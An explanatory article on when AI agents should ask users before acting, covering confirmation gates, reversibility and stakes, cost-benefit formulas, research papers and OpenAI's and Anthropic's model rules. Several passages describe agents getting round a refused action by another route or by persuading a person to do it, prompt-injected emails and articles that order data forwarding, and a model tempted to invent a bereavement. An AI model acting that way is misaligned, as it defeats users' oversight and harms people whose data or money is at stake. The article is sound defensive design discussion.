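# When AI agents should ask before acting: confirmation based on reversibility and stakes

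## What a confirmation gate does

A confirmation gate is the rule and software that hold an AI agent's proposed action until a person approves or rejects it. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling software tools, with effects outside the conversation. Agents now send messages, spend money and delete data for their users. Developers commonly let an agent take minor steps freely but make it ask a person before any step that is irreversible, costly or visible to others.

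Ordinary software has long used "Are you sure?" boxes to confirm commands that a person has just given. An agent's confirmation prompt is for an action that the model chose, sometimes dozens of steps after the person last typed anything, and the person may not have known about the action until the prompt appeared.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, was published by OpenAI in December 2023, when models such as GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. It describes a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The user does not live in Japan, but the agent buys an expensive plane ticket there, and the user notices too late for a refund. Several parties could have prevented this: the developer by making the model more reliable, the company running the service by blocking any action without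 explicit approval, the user by not delegating purchases, and the airline by requiring a human's consent. The paper is mainly about who should answer for such harms, and approval is one of its seven practices. It proposes approval for decisions too important to delegate at even a small risk of error, such as a large irreversible payment. For lesser actions, it proposes a ledger that the user can read afterwards, provided those actions are easier to reverse. The paper already contains much of the present arrangement, but it leaves open which actions should need approval and how the answer should change with the model's measured reliability.

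### The agent loop

A language model without tools only produces text. A program around it, called a harness, turns it into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a single request to a program, such as to read a file, send an email or make a payment. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, so one user instruction can lead to hundreds of calls.

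The model never accesses a mailbox or bank account directly. It writes a request, the harness carries it out, and a confirmation gate sits between those two steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets developers use their own code to change or block a tool call before it runs. If a call needs a person's permission, Anthropic's software waits for an answer, indefinitely if nobody replies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers the same kind of pause. The agent stops before a specific function, and the application receives the function's name and parameter values to show the user, who approves or rejects the call.

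After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Its next request may therefore be an attempt to do the same thing by another route, which the gate also has to detect.

A confirmation gate can also be an instruction in the model's prompt. Codex, for example, includes instructions in the prompt on when to ask the user before running a command. This kind of gate is weaker than a pause in the harness, which doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

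### An inbox and an invoice

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Clear out my inbox and pay the outstanding invoice." The agent might take five kinds of steps. The sums and names here are invented.

| Step | Can the user get back to the earlier state? | Loss if the step was wrong | Who else can see it? | Would a typical gate hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 600 messages | Nothing to restore | Little, from reading alone | Nobody | No |
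| Archive the newsletters | Yes, by moving them back | Little | Nobody | No |
| Delete old messages | Yes from a trash folder, no after permanent deletion | Anything from nothing to a lost contract | Nobody | Only permanent deletion |
| Reply to the supplier, Hallam Print | No, once the message has gone | Usually little, more if the reply makes a promise | The supplier | Yes |
| Pay Hallam Print £1,840 | Sometimes, with help from the bank or the payee | Up to £1,840 | The supplier and the bank | Yes |

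Developers and users can draw the line in the last column elsewhere. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let a user allow, block or require approval for each kind of action, so that Claude may always read a calendar but must ask before it sends an invitation. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for organisations that deploy agents, sets out four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, the user would have to approve every action, even reading the inbox. At the second, the agent asks at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, which would include paying the invoice and probably the deletions. At the third, it asks only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. If that amount were £2,000, the agent would pay Hallam Print without asking.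 At the loosest level, the agent never asks, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

### Reversibility, stakes and visibility

The middle columns of the table correspond to three properties which people tend to run together.

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with little effort or expense before harm follows. A user can move archived messages back, but if the agent kept no list of what it moved, sorting them out takes an afternoon, which is too much effort for the action to count as reversible. A trash folder helps only if the user looks inside before it empties. The cheesecake buyer's ticket was refundable for a while, but that did not help because the buyer had not noticed it.

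An action's stakes are the loss that would remain after every possible repair if the action turned out not to be what the user wanted. An action is externally visible if people or systems other than the user can see it or react to it.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* also treats stakes and reversibility as separate factors, and adds a factor for what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering past sessions. Its table of examples lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as "irreversible". These categories are a reasonable start but too coarse for a gate, because some actions in each can be undone. Microsoft's guidance for designers of Windows programs says that deleting a file usually needs no confirmation, since the user can recover it from the Recycle Bin. Even email has a partial exception, because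 Gmail holds a sent message for several seconds so that people can undo it, as Matuschak points out in *Prefer undo to confirmation steps*. But this only cancels the message before it goes out, and a person who has handed the inbox to an agent probably won't be watching the screen in time to use it.

An action's stakes don't determine whether it can be reversed or whether other people will see it. If a bank holds a £40,000 transfer overnight and will recall it on request, the user can get the money back until morning. A one-line "thanks" sent to the wrong colleague can't be unsent, but it does no harm. Permanently deleting the only copy of a signed contract may be the worst of these mistakes, even though nobody else can see it happen.

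Reversibility and stakes are partly dependent, however. Stakes here mean the loss that remains after repair, so a fully reversible action has low stakes almost by definition, while an irreversible one may have high stakes or none. Partnership on AI instead measures how serious the consequences could be if the agent fails, which makes the £40,000 transfer a high-stakes action whether or not the bank can recall it. Measuring the loss after repair avoids counting reversibility twice, but it depends on somebody noticing the failure in time to repair it.

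Visibility needs to be considered separately because other people act on what they see. Once Hallam Print has read that the money is on its way, it may start the next job, and restoring messages in the user's mailbox won't change that. Similarly, an organiser can cancel a calendar invitation in seconds, but the guests will still have seen it.

### The parts of a gate and its two errors

A working gate has six parts, and the invoice passes through them in order.

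1. A written policy lays down which actions need approval, here "ask before any payment". It belongs to the agent's scope of autonomy, the agreed limits on the subgoals, tools, money, time and data it may use without asking.
2. Some way of sorting actions determines whether this tool call falls under the policy. If the agent pays through a bank's website, the request may be no more than a click at a certain spot on the screen, and something has to recognise that click as a payment.
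3. A prompt puts the action in front of the user. The name of a function and its parameters may come down to an amount and an account number. Shavit and colleagues already saw a key challenge in giving the user enough context to understand what the approval implies.
4. The user answers. Anthropic's software allows for more than yes and no: the person can change the details before the call runs, refuse and suggest something else, or approve and have matching calls skip the prompt in future.
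5. Enforcement makes the answer binding. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that gets round a forbidden action by emailing a human and persuading them to do it. An agent that may not pay Hallam Print could, on the same pattern, write to the user's accountant and ask for the payment.
6. Recovery deals with what went through anyway, or stopped halfway. The OpenAI white paper's example is an agent that someone switches off after it has sent two of five invitations to a meeting; its authors suggest that the agent prepare a notice to those two guests in advance.

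An agent can make two errors in deciding whether to ask. A needless prompt is a request to confirm a low-risk action that the user wanted, such as archiving a newsletter. A missed prompt occurs when a harmful or unwanted action runs without the confirmation it should have had. If the agent asks and the user approves a payment to a fraudster, the agent has made neither error, because it was right to ask. The approval instead lowers the catch rate, which is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops when shown them.

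Raising the threshold for confirmation reduces unnecessary interruptions but lets more mistakes through. The right threshold depends on how disruptive an interruption is, how harmful a mistake would be, and approval fatigue, the tendency of people who have seen many prompts to approve without reading.

A confirmation gate would be impractical if dangerous steps were common, but they seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. At that rate, a gate that stopped only for irreversible actions would fire about once in 125 calls. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the calls and saw each one in isolation. Nearly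 half of them also came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files many times without sending anything to anyone. An agent answering mail all day would reach irreversible steps far more often. *SABER*, a paper on the mistakes of such agents, reports that failures cluster at the small share of steps that change something. It also reports that errors become more frequent as the text the model has to keep track of grows longer, which makes a mistake more likely with the invoice, since the agent comes to it after 600 messages.

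### Confirmations and clarifying questions

An agent can also stop because it does not know what the user wants. It then asks a clarifying question, such as "Do you mean the March invoice or the April one?", whereas a confirmation asks permission to act, as in "May I pay £1,840 to Hallam Print?" Anthropic's software sends both through the same channel and pauses for both, so they can look alike to the user. Anthropic studied a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that when Claude stopped itself, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Another 13% of these stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 11% were to seek approval before an action.

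The two differ in what triggers them. An agent asks a clarifying question only when it detects its own uncertainty. Developers can train agents to do this, and Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic adds that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that misreads a request but is sure of its reading won't ask, as presumably happened with the cheesecake agent and Japan.

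A confirmation gate works even when the agent has no doubts. If an agent sent to buy flour is about to buy a plane ticket, the gate fires because the action is a purchase, and the user sees the mistake. An agent told to clear out an inbox might take "clear out" to mean "delete for good" and never ask what the phrase meant, but a prompt to delete 600 messages permanently shows the user how it read the instruction. A gate also helps when someone else misleads the agent. Anthropic gives the example of an email that contains an order to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A model that falls for this won't alert the user, but a gate on outgoing mail gives the user a chance to notice the strange address before anything is sent.

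This works only if the prompt shows the detail that is wrong. A user who saw only "Pay invoice? Yes/No" would be as likely to approve the wrong invoice as the right one. Confirmation also works only for actions that the gate holds. If the agent had taken "clear out" to mean "archive everything", no prompt would have appeared, and the user would have found an empty inbox, with the week's unread mail somewhere in the archive.

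## When asking is worth the interruption

A confirmation prompt takes the user's time whenever it appears, but it prevents harm only if the action was unwanted and the user notices. Whether an agent should ask before acting therefore depends on the chance p that the action is unwanted, the harm L it would then cause, the chance d that the user would catch it, and the time c that asking takes.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user pays c every time, and the unwanted actions that the user fails to catch still cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. Asking is cheaper when c + p × (1 − d) × L is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

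p × d × L > c

The threshold is the level of stakes at which the two sides are equal, L = c / (p × d). The agent should ask before acting only when the stakes are above this threshold.

Suppose that a prompt takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time and that 1% of actions are unwanted. The threshold is about $56 for a careful user who catches 90% of the unwanted actions, and about $368 for a user who catches 13.6%, a rate that researchers have measured in people reviewing agents' actions. This example and the ones that follow only illustrate how the rule behaves. All their inputs are assumed, including that the measured rate would apply to this user.

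An action with stakes of $200 carries an expected loss of $2 for both the careful user and the inattentive one. A prompt that costs 50 cents reduces that loss by $1.80 for the careful user but by only 27 cents for the inattentive one, so under the rule the agent should not ask the inattentive user. That user still faces the $2 expected loss. To reduce it, the developer would have to make the model more reliable, make the action easier to undo, or forbid the action.

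Reversibility affects L. If r is the chance that somebody notices the mistake and undoes it in time, U the cost of undoing it and F the loss if that fails, then L = r × U + (1 − r) × F. Suppose the agent moves a contract worth $3,000 to the trash folder, and restoring it would take $1 of effort. L is about $151 with a 95% chance of recovery and about $31 with a 99% chance. If the agent deletes the contract permanently, L is $3,000. With a threshold of $56, the agent would ask at 95% but not at 99%, so whether it asks can depend on a difference of a few percentage points in how reliably people check their trash. Users who approve prompts unread probably don't check it often, so inattention can raise L as well as the threshold.

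*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a similar term for the chance that the user will correct the agent after it acts. That chance is zero if the action ends the exchange.

### A hundred actions

A single threshold doesn't account for how each prompt affects the next one. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, again with p = 1% and c = $0.50, of which 95 have stakes of $5 and five have stakes of $2,000. Suppose also that the user's catch rate is 0.6 with only five prompts to answer, but approval fatigue cuts it to 0.1 with 100.

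| Policy | Cost of prompts | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | $0 | $104.75 | about $105 |
| Ask about all 100 actions | $50 | $94.28 | about $144 |
| Ask about the five costly actions | $2.50 | $44.75 | about $47 |
| The same, but the sorting misses 17% of the five | $2.08 | $54.95 | about $57 |

Asking about everything is worse than never asking. The 95 prompts for cheap actions cost $47.50 and would save only $4.75 even if the user caught every mistake. They also lower the catch rate on the five costly actions from 0.6 to 0.1, which adds $50 in expected losses, or about 53 cents per cheap prompt. This brings the cost of each needless prompt here to about twice that of the time it takes to answer.

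The result depends only partly on the assumed fatigue. If the user could keep up a catch rate of 0.6 through all 100 prompts, the total cost would be about $92, which is less than never asking but still almost twice the cost of asking about five. Those five prompts would save at least as much as they cost even if the user caught only one mistake in 40. The last row uses a 17% miss rate, which one developer has reported for its own sorting software. This adds about $10, so imperfect sorting is still much better than none in this example.

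### Acting, asking and doing nothing

This kind of calculation is older than language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz used expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, to work out when software should act on a user's behalf. His example was LookOut, a program that read emails as the user opened them in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

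Horvitz assigns a value from 0 to 1 to each combination of what the software does and what the user wants. The values below are invented.

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if the probability is below 21%, ask between 21% and 62.5%, and act above that. If it also sent invitations, a wrong guess would reach other people, and the value of an unwanted action might drop from 0.4 to 0. The threshold for acting would then rise to 81%. Horvitz also lets the values change with the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone absorbed in other work, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold is lower for a rushed user, who loses more if the program fails to help.

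The rule p × d × L > c sets the boundary between asking and acting, with the loss L in dollars and the catch rate d as an explicit term. Horvitz's scheme includes everything that happens after a question in the value of asking, so it has no separate term for a user who agrees without reading. That was a reasonable simplification for LookOut, where a mistake left the user with a window to close. For a $2,000 action with a catch rate of 0.6, the agent would have to be more than 99.96% sure before it acted without asking, and it is hard to see how anyone could check a confidence estimate that precisely.

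The simple rule leaves out a third option, doing nothing, which is often available. An agent that can't tell whether the user wants old messages deleted can leave them where they are. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's approach to language-model agents with four modes (silent, ask, assist and act) and separate penalties for interruptions, questions, wrong or reversed actions, and lost privacy.

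### Waiting for information

Economists have another argument for caution before irreversible steps. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of natural areas when the benefits of preserving them are uncertain. Once somebody has built on the land, later discoveries about its value can't change the decision. Preserving it keeps both choices open, which gives preservation extra value even for a risk-neutral decision-maker. Economists call this quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made a similar case under the name "irreversibility effect". According to the OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis, the argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

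Suppose that permanently deleting old messages would save $10 in storage fees, but there is a 1% chance that the user needs one of them and would lose $800 without it. Deleting now is worth $2 on average. If the user will know within a week whether they need any of the messages, and the delay costs $1, waiting is worth $8.90 on average, because the agent can keep the messages if the user needs them. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning, here $7.90, from the net advantage of postponing, here $6.90 after subtracting the $1 cost of delay.

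Some of this information arrives without the agent asking for it. The supplier may send a corrected invoice, or a later message may show that the user still needs an old one. An agent can therefore leave its irreversible steps until last and ask about them then, when less is uncertain.

The irreversibility effect holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices. It can fail when the decision-maker chooses how much to commit, although *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. Most tool calls, such as sending an email, are all-or-nothing.

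### Where the rule is weak

An agent does not know p or L, but a rough estimate of p is often enough. With c = $0.50 and d = 0.6, a prompt for a $2,000 action is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 2,400 chance that the user doesn't want the action, and few people would trust an agent to be better than that. A prompt for a $5 action is worthwhile only if the chance is above one in six. The precise value of p matters only between these extremes. For a $100 action, the break-even chance is 0.8%, close to the assumed 1%.

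The decision therefore depends heavily on L, and a good estimate of p can't replace it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that, under certain assumptions about losses, comparing a calibrated risk estimate with a threshold is the best policy for a one-step decision. But two agents that are equally likely to fail may differ greatly in how easily they can recover. The catch rate is also unknown, although an agent might learn it. *Learning to Trust* (2025) describes an agent that can accept a penalty to ask for a suggestion and adapts to how reliable its adviser is.

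Delay can cost far more than the user's attention. In one test problem in *Learning to Trust*, the agent must stop to ask while the target it is chasing keeps moving. An agent that asks at midnight may not get an answer until eight in the morning. If each hour of waiting costs $20, c rises to $160.50, and the careful user's threshold rises from $56 to nearly $18,000. Sometimes waiting allows irreversible harm, as when a fraudster empties an account while the agent waits for permission to freeze it. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general condition for investors, which is that they should commit only when deferring costs more than the expected value of what they would learn by waiting. If a reversible stopgap is available, such as a temporary freeze, the agent could use it and then ask.

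Delay also limits how many times an agent should check the same answer. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses a robot that asks a person which of two goals they want, checks the answer by asking again, and starts over if the answers disagree. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time and each exchange reduces the value of the outcome by 1%, the robot should check once before acting. By the paper's formula, the expected value is 0.891 of the full value with no check, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two.

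Losses may also fall on people who never see the prompt. If an agent forwards a spreadsheet of colleagues' salaries to a client, the user may lose little while the colleagues lose a lot. Including their losses in L would make the agent ask, but a user who doesn't mind the leak will approve it even after reading the prompt carefully. The user's approval then does little to protect the colleagues, so the gate would have to ask someone else or block the action.

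Finally, p and L may be correlated. In the example of 100 actions, suppose that the five costly ones are each 5% likely to be unwanted and the other 95 about 0.8%, so that the average is still 1%. The expected loss without prompts rises from $105 to about $504. There are two reasons to expect a positive correlation. *SABER* reported that failures cluster at steps that change something, and anyone who plants a malicious instruction in an email will aim it at a payment or a confidential file. But the correlation could be negative if developers train a model to take particular care with payments. A developer who has measured only the average error rate therefore can't tell how much loss to expect from the costly actions.

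### Agents that calculate or learn when to ask

p × d × L is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which is how much better the final decision is likely to be with an answer than without one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate it during tasks. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, simulates the possible answers to a question, and estimates how much each answer would improve its final choice. It asks the most valuable question if its estimated improvement exceeds a set penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

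Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned only the alternatives. But it could ask too many questions when the penalty for each one was high. At the highest penalty in one series of tests, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Its probability estimates were also less accurate for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals, even though a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much.

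The value-of-information rule did less well in a later study, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), which tested an adapted version on eight models serving simulated customers. The rule did not reduce the burden on the user at all, but a hard limit on questions did. Allowing one, two or three questions per task cut the study's measure of attention cost by 73%, 52% and 36% respectively. The agents kept 86–94% of their total task score, but this understates the loss from asking less, because they earned much of that score without asking anything. They kept only 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking.

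These limits applied to discretionary questions, not to confirmations required by the task's rules, so they are not evidence for limiting how often an agent asks before making payments. The study does give some idea of what c depends on. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and judged which was more tiring. Their judgments tracked whether the questions were worth asking, while the length of the questions hardly mattered. If that holds for real users, a needless prompt burdens them more than a useful one, so c varies even though the formula treats it as constant.

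Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that an uncertain agent should act without asking when one action would be acceptable under every preference the user might have. For example, if the user might want either the earliest flight or the cheapest, and one flight is both, asking which they prefer wouldn't change the choice. When no single action suits every possible preference, the agent should ask, and when no action can meet the request, it should propose the least disruptive change to the user's constraints.

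Developers can also train an agent to decide when to ask. *PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that help people with daily tasks, gives the robot 1 point for correctly not asking and −1 for failing to ask when it should have. A necessary question earns 1 point minus a penalty for asking, and an unnecessary one incurs only the penalty. The paper describes this as penalizing missed questions strongly and needless ones mildly, but a robot that asks needlessly also misses the point it would have earned by not asking. Asking therefore gives a higher expected score only when the probability that the question is needed exceeds (1 + the penalty for asking) / 3. Even with no penalty for asking, that probability would have to be more than a third. The rewards also don't depend on L, so failing to ask would carry the same penalty whether the robot broke a vase or moved a cup.

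Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, included irreversible errors in the calculation. They stopped agents at 1,036 points in simulated tasks, copied the simulation, and tried every available kind of step from each point: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. They then trained a small model to predict how each step would affect task success, interaction cost and the risk of a critical error, which they define as an irreversible action carried out without the required authorisation.

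When Liu and colleagues compared 18 ways of choosing a step, always asking and always committing came last. Their trained controller came first, but only narrowly ahead of the best fixed choice. On complete tasks of unfamiliar kinds, it raised average benchmark scores by 0.02 to 0.06, with considerable uncertainty. But critical errors became more frequent in every evaluation of the final system where the researchers reported them. They call the improvement a gain in competence, not safety. This shows the danger of combining success and harm in one score, since an agent can raise the total while making more of the mistakes that a gate is meant to prevent. The training data was also unstable, with the best step changing at 345 of 725 decision points across three repeated runs.

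Most models do no explicit calculation, but their choices can still depend on stakes and reversibility. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in one feature, such as whether a deletion went to the trash or was permanent. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points, and making the action visible to others had almost no effect. The effect sizes for stakes and reversibility are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs used to test them also changed something else.

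All ten models asked the user less often when they carried out tasks with tools than when they judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But when Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that determined whether they should ask, they were 97.3% to 100% accurate, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions.

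## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules for models require

An agent with a written policy, like the one in Pochampally's test, has less to estimate at each step. OpenAI publishes a general policy called the Model Spec, Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and each company trains its models on its own document. The Model Spec relies mainly on rules about what the user has agreed to, while the constitution mostly describes what Claude should weigh and leaves the decision to Claude's judgement.

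### Who can override a rule

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are system rules set by OpenAI, then developers' instructions, users' instructions and guidelines. The Spec also contains defaults at the lower levels. A user or developer can override a user-level default only by saying so explicitly, while context alone can override a guideline.

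Web pages, emails and tool results have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. An email that says to delete everything without asking doesn't give the agent permission to do so.

In September 2025, OpenAI added the two sections that matter most for confirmation. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it did so after releasing ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can take actions in the world. One section requires the agent to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, and the other requires it to control its side effects and tell the user about them. Both were root rules in the October 2025 edition, but OpenAI has since lowered the authority of the section on side effects.

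### Agreeing on the limits in advance

OpenAI accepts that asking before every step would often be impractical, so it requires the agent and the user to agree on a scope of autonomy. The scope covers the permitted subgoals, the acceptable side effects and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. Acceptable side effects might include spending a certain amount of money or using certain data. Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

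OpenAI recommends keeping the scope as a semi-structured record, with fields such as the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Software can then check a proposed payment against the maximum without interpreting a conversation.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the agent to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the agent says it will book flights from San Francisco, a hotel for three nights and local transport, spend no more than $4,000 in total and finish within 24 hours. It also says it is assuming the user prefers non-stop flights, then asks for corrections and permission to start.

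If the user agrees, a single prompt covers the whole trip. The user never mentioned a budget, so the $4,000 is the agent's proposal, which the user can lower before agreeing. They can also catch a wrong date or airport, but not a bad hotel, because the agent hasn't chosen one yet. Approval in advance reduces the number of prompts, but users catch fewer of the mistakes that only show up in the details. An agent could make up for some of this by choosing refundable bookings.

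A product's design can also set the scope. In another example, a user has switched on a setting that applies code changes automatically and asks for a fix to a memory leak. The agent changes the code without asking, then explains what it did. This is convenient, but it assumes that the user understood the setting and remembers that it is on.

OpenAI requires an agent to stay within its scope, even when an out-of-scope action seems to be in the user's best interest. If the agent can't finish the task within that scope, or could do much better with a wider one, it should tell the user and ask. It must not hack, deceive, acquire resources, start sub-agents or modify itself without explicit authorisation. If it hands work to sub-agents or third parties, it must make sure they follow the same limits and obey any later request to stop.

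OpenAI also warns against scopes that are too narrow, because repeated requests to confirm trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". It therefore treats needless prompts as a safety problem as well as a nuisance.

### Limiting side effects

Even when acting within the scope of its permission, an agent should take actions no broader than the task needs and avoid "bad surprises", which OpenAI defines as unexpected, lasting negative outcomes that the user might not have intended to allow.

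OpenAI's list of side effects includes purchases, sent emails, deleted files, changes to external documents, wider permissions and delegation to a sub-agent. It also includes generating text, since that can use up the user's time and money, and requests to tools that contain sensitive data. In one example, a user gives their income and social security number and asks whether they qualify for a tax credit. The agent finds a web page that offers an instant check if it puts both numbers into the page's address. Opening that address would send the numbers to a stranger, so the agent should look for official guidance instead. A system that allows every "read" action without confirmation would let the agent open the address, because opening a page looks like reading.

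The agent should prefer methods that are easy to reverse and that disrupt the user and other people as little as possible. OpenAI adds that actions the agent can reverse by itself are better than those it needs the user's help to reverse. This refinement is useful because a mistake that only the user can undo will last at least until the user notices it.

OpenAI requires that, before an irreversible action, an agent try to limit the damage if its plan fails or someone shuts it down halfway. The agent might back up the current state, do a successful dry run, or record what it did and how to reverse it. It should also make its work easy for authorised people to follow and interrupt. OpenAI doesn't require all of these measures every time.

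OpenAI applies these rules to an inbox much like the one in the earlier example. A user asks the agent to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete promotional emails from the last six months. The agent points out that both steps could be hard to undo. It offers to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. In OpenAI's example of a violation, the agent starts unsubscribing and deleting without checking with the user first.

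With this suggestion, the agent both lowers the stakes and asks for confirmation. The suggestion also departs from the request, since the user said "deleting" and may have wanted the storage space, so the agent asks whether the user would prefer something else. That question would be harder to justify if the user had already said they wanted the messages permanently gone.

The Spec also says an agent should lean towards asking before a potentially harmful action when the instruction doesn't fit what the user seems to want, may be missing a word such as "not", or came from an unclear source. For example, a user pastes in an article and asks for an email summarising it, but the article ends with a request to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. The agent should write the summary, point out the strange request and send nothing unless the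 user asks again.

If the agent is still unsure of the user's priorities, it can make reasonable assumptions as long as the result would be acceptable in every plausible case and carries no significant unapproved risk. Li and colleagues' rule for uncertain agents is similar.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI's notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 editions list no changes to either section. The December update mainly concerned teenage users, and the August update covered subjects such as false premises and how the model describes its own abilities.

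The 29 October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec changed the rules on side effects. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the changelog describes the control of side effects as a user-level principle with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. OpenAI also reorganised the Spec around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

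The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets this demotion from root level, but reports that Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, thought it made no practical difference because of what the user could already do. That is plausible for users, who could always widen the scope by agreeing to a deletion, but less convincing for developers. The 2025 rules let a developer explicitly override a user-level default, and thezvi finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. A company that builds an email agent could therefore tell it to skip backups, which it could not do when the rule was at root level, and the company's customers might never see that instruction.

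One part of the old section is still a root rule. The model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, an agent that mistook a real database for a practice one might delete it without taking precautions.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the London example keeps the same $4,000 limit and 24-hour deadline, and that the agent must still respect its limits even when crossing them would benefit the user. Clubic also describes two new cases. In the first, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but customer service will make an exception only for bereaved travellers. The vague phrase "by any means" doesn't authorise everything that might work, so the model may not invent a death in the family. It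 has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

In the second case, the user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. If Hallam Print's £1,840 invoice were recurring, an agent with this permission could normally pay it straight away. The exception matters because someone who wants to divert a payment has to change the account it goes to but can leave the amount well below the limit, so a rule based only on the amount would miss the fraud.

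The new edition also forbids the model to get round a restriction by delegating the action or doing it indirectly. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to pay an invoice can't ask the user's accountant to pay it instead. Thezvi thinks most of the line edits are improvements, but criticises many of the new examples because several good reasons all support the same answer. Such examples don't show a model what to do when the reasons conflict. This criticism could also apply to the invoice example, since few people would want an agent to ignore suspicious bank details.

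### Judgement in Anthropic's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith explain why Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules. Rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to identify, and they are harder for a manipulator to argue away. But they don't cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. Anthropic also worries that training on a narrow rule could change the model's character more broadly. A model that always recommends professional help, even when that doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

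The same could happen with confirmation. A model trained to ask before every deletion, however trivial, might learn that it asks in order to shift blame to the user. No experiment in the constitution tests this, but the possibility is a reason to explain a confirmation rule to a model as well as impose it.

Anthropic says a model can err by checking in or asking more than necessary on a simple agentic task, or by causing severe or irreversible harm in an agentic task, even if someone asked for the action. Askell and Carlsmith say an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, because failing to help usually has drawbacks, though they are sometimes worth accepting.

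A scheme based purely on scope can miss harm to people other than the user. If a user approves leaking their colleagues' salaries, the leak is within the agreed scope, but it still harms the colleagues. Anthropic distinguishes between the people whose instructions Claude should follow and the people whose interests it should consider, and the colleagues belong to the second group. OpenAI partly achieves the same result by asking for minimal disruption to non-users.

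Anthropic recognises that stopping to wait for a human can greatly delay a long autonomous task. Claude should look for ways to avoid that delay, such as asking someone a question while it continues with other work, or making choices that are clear and reversible. It should take special care before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the time.

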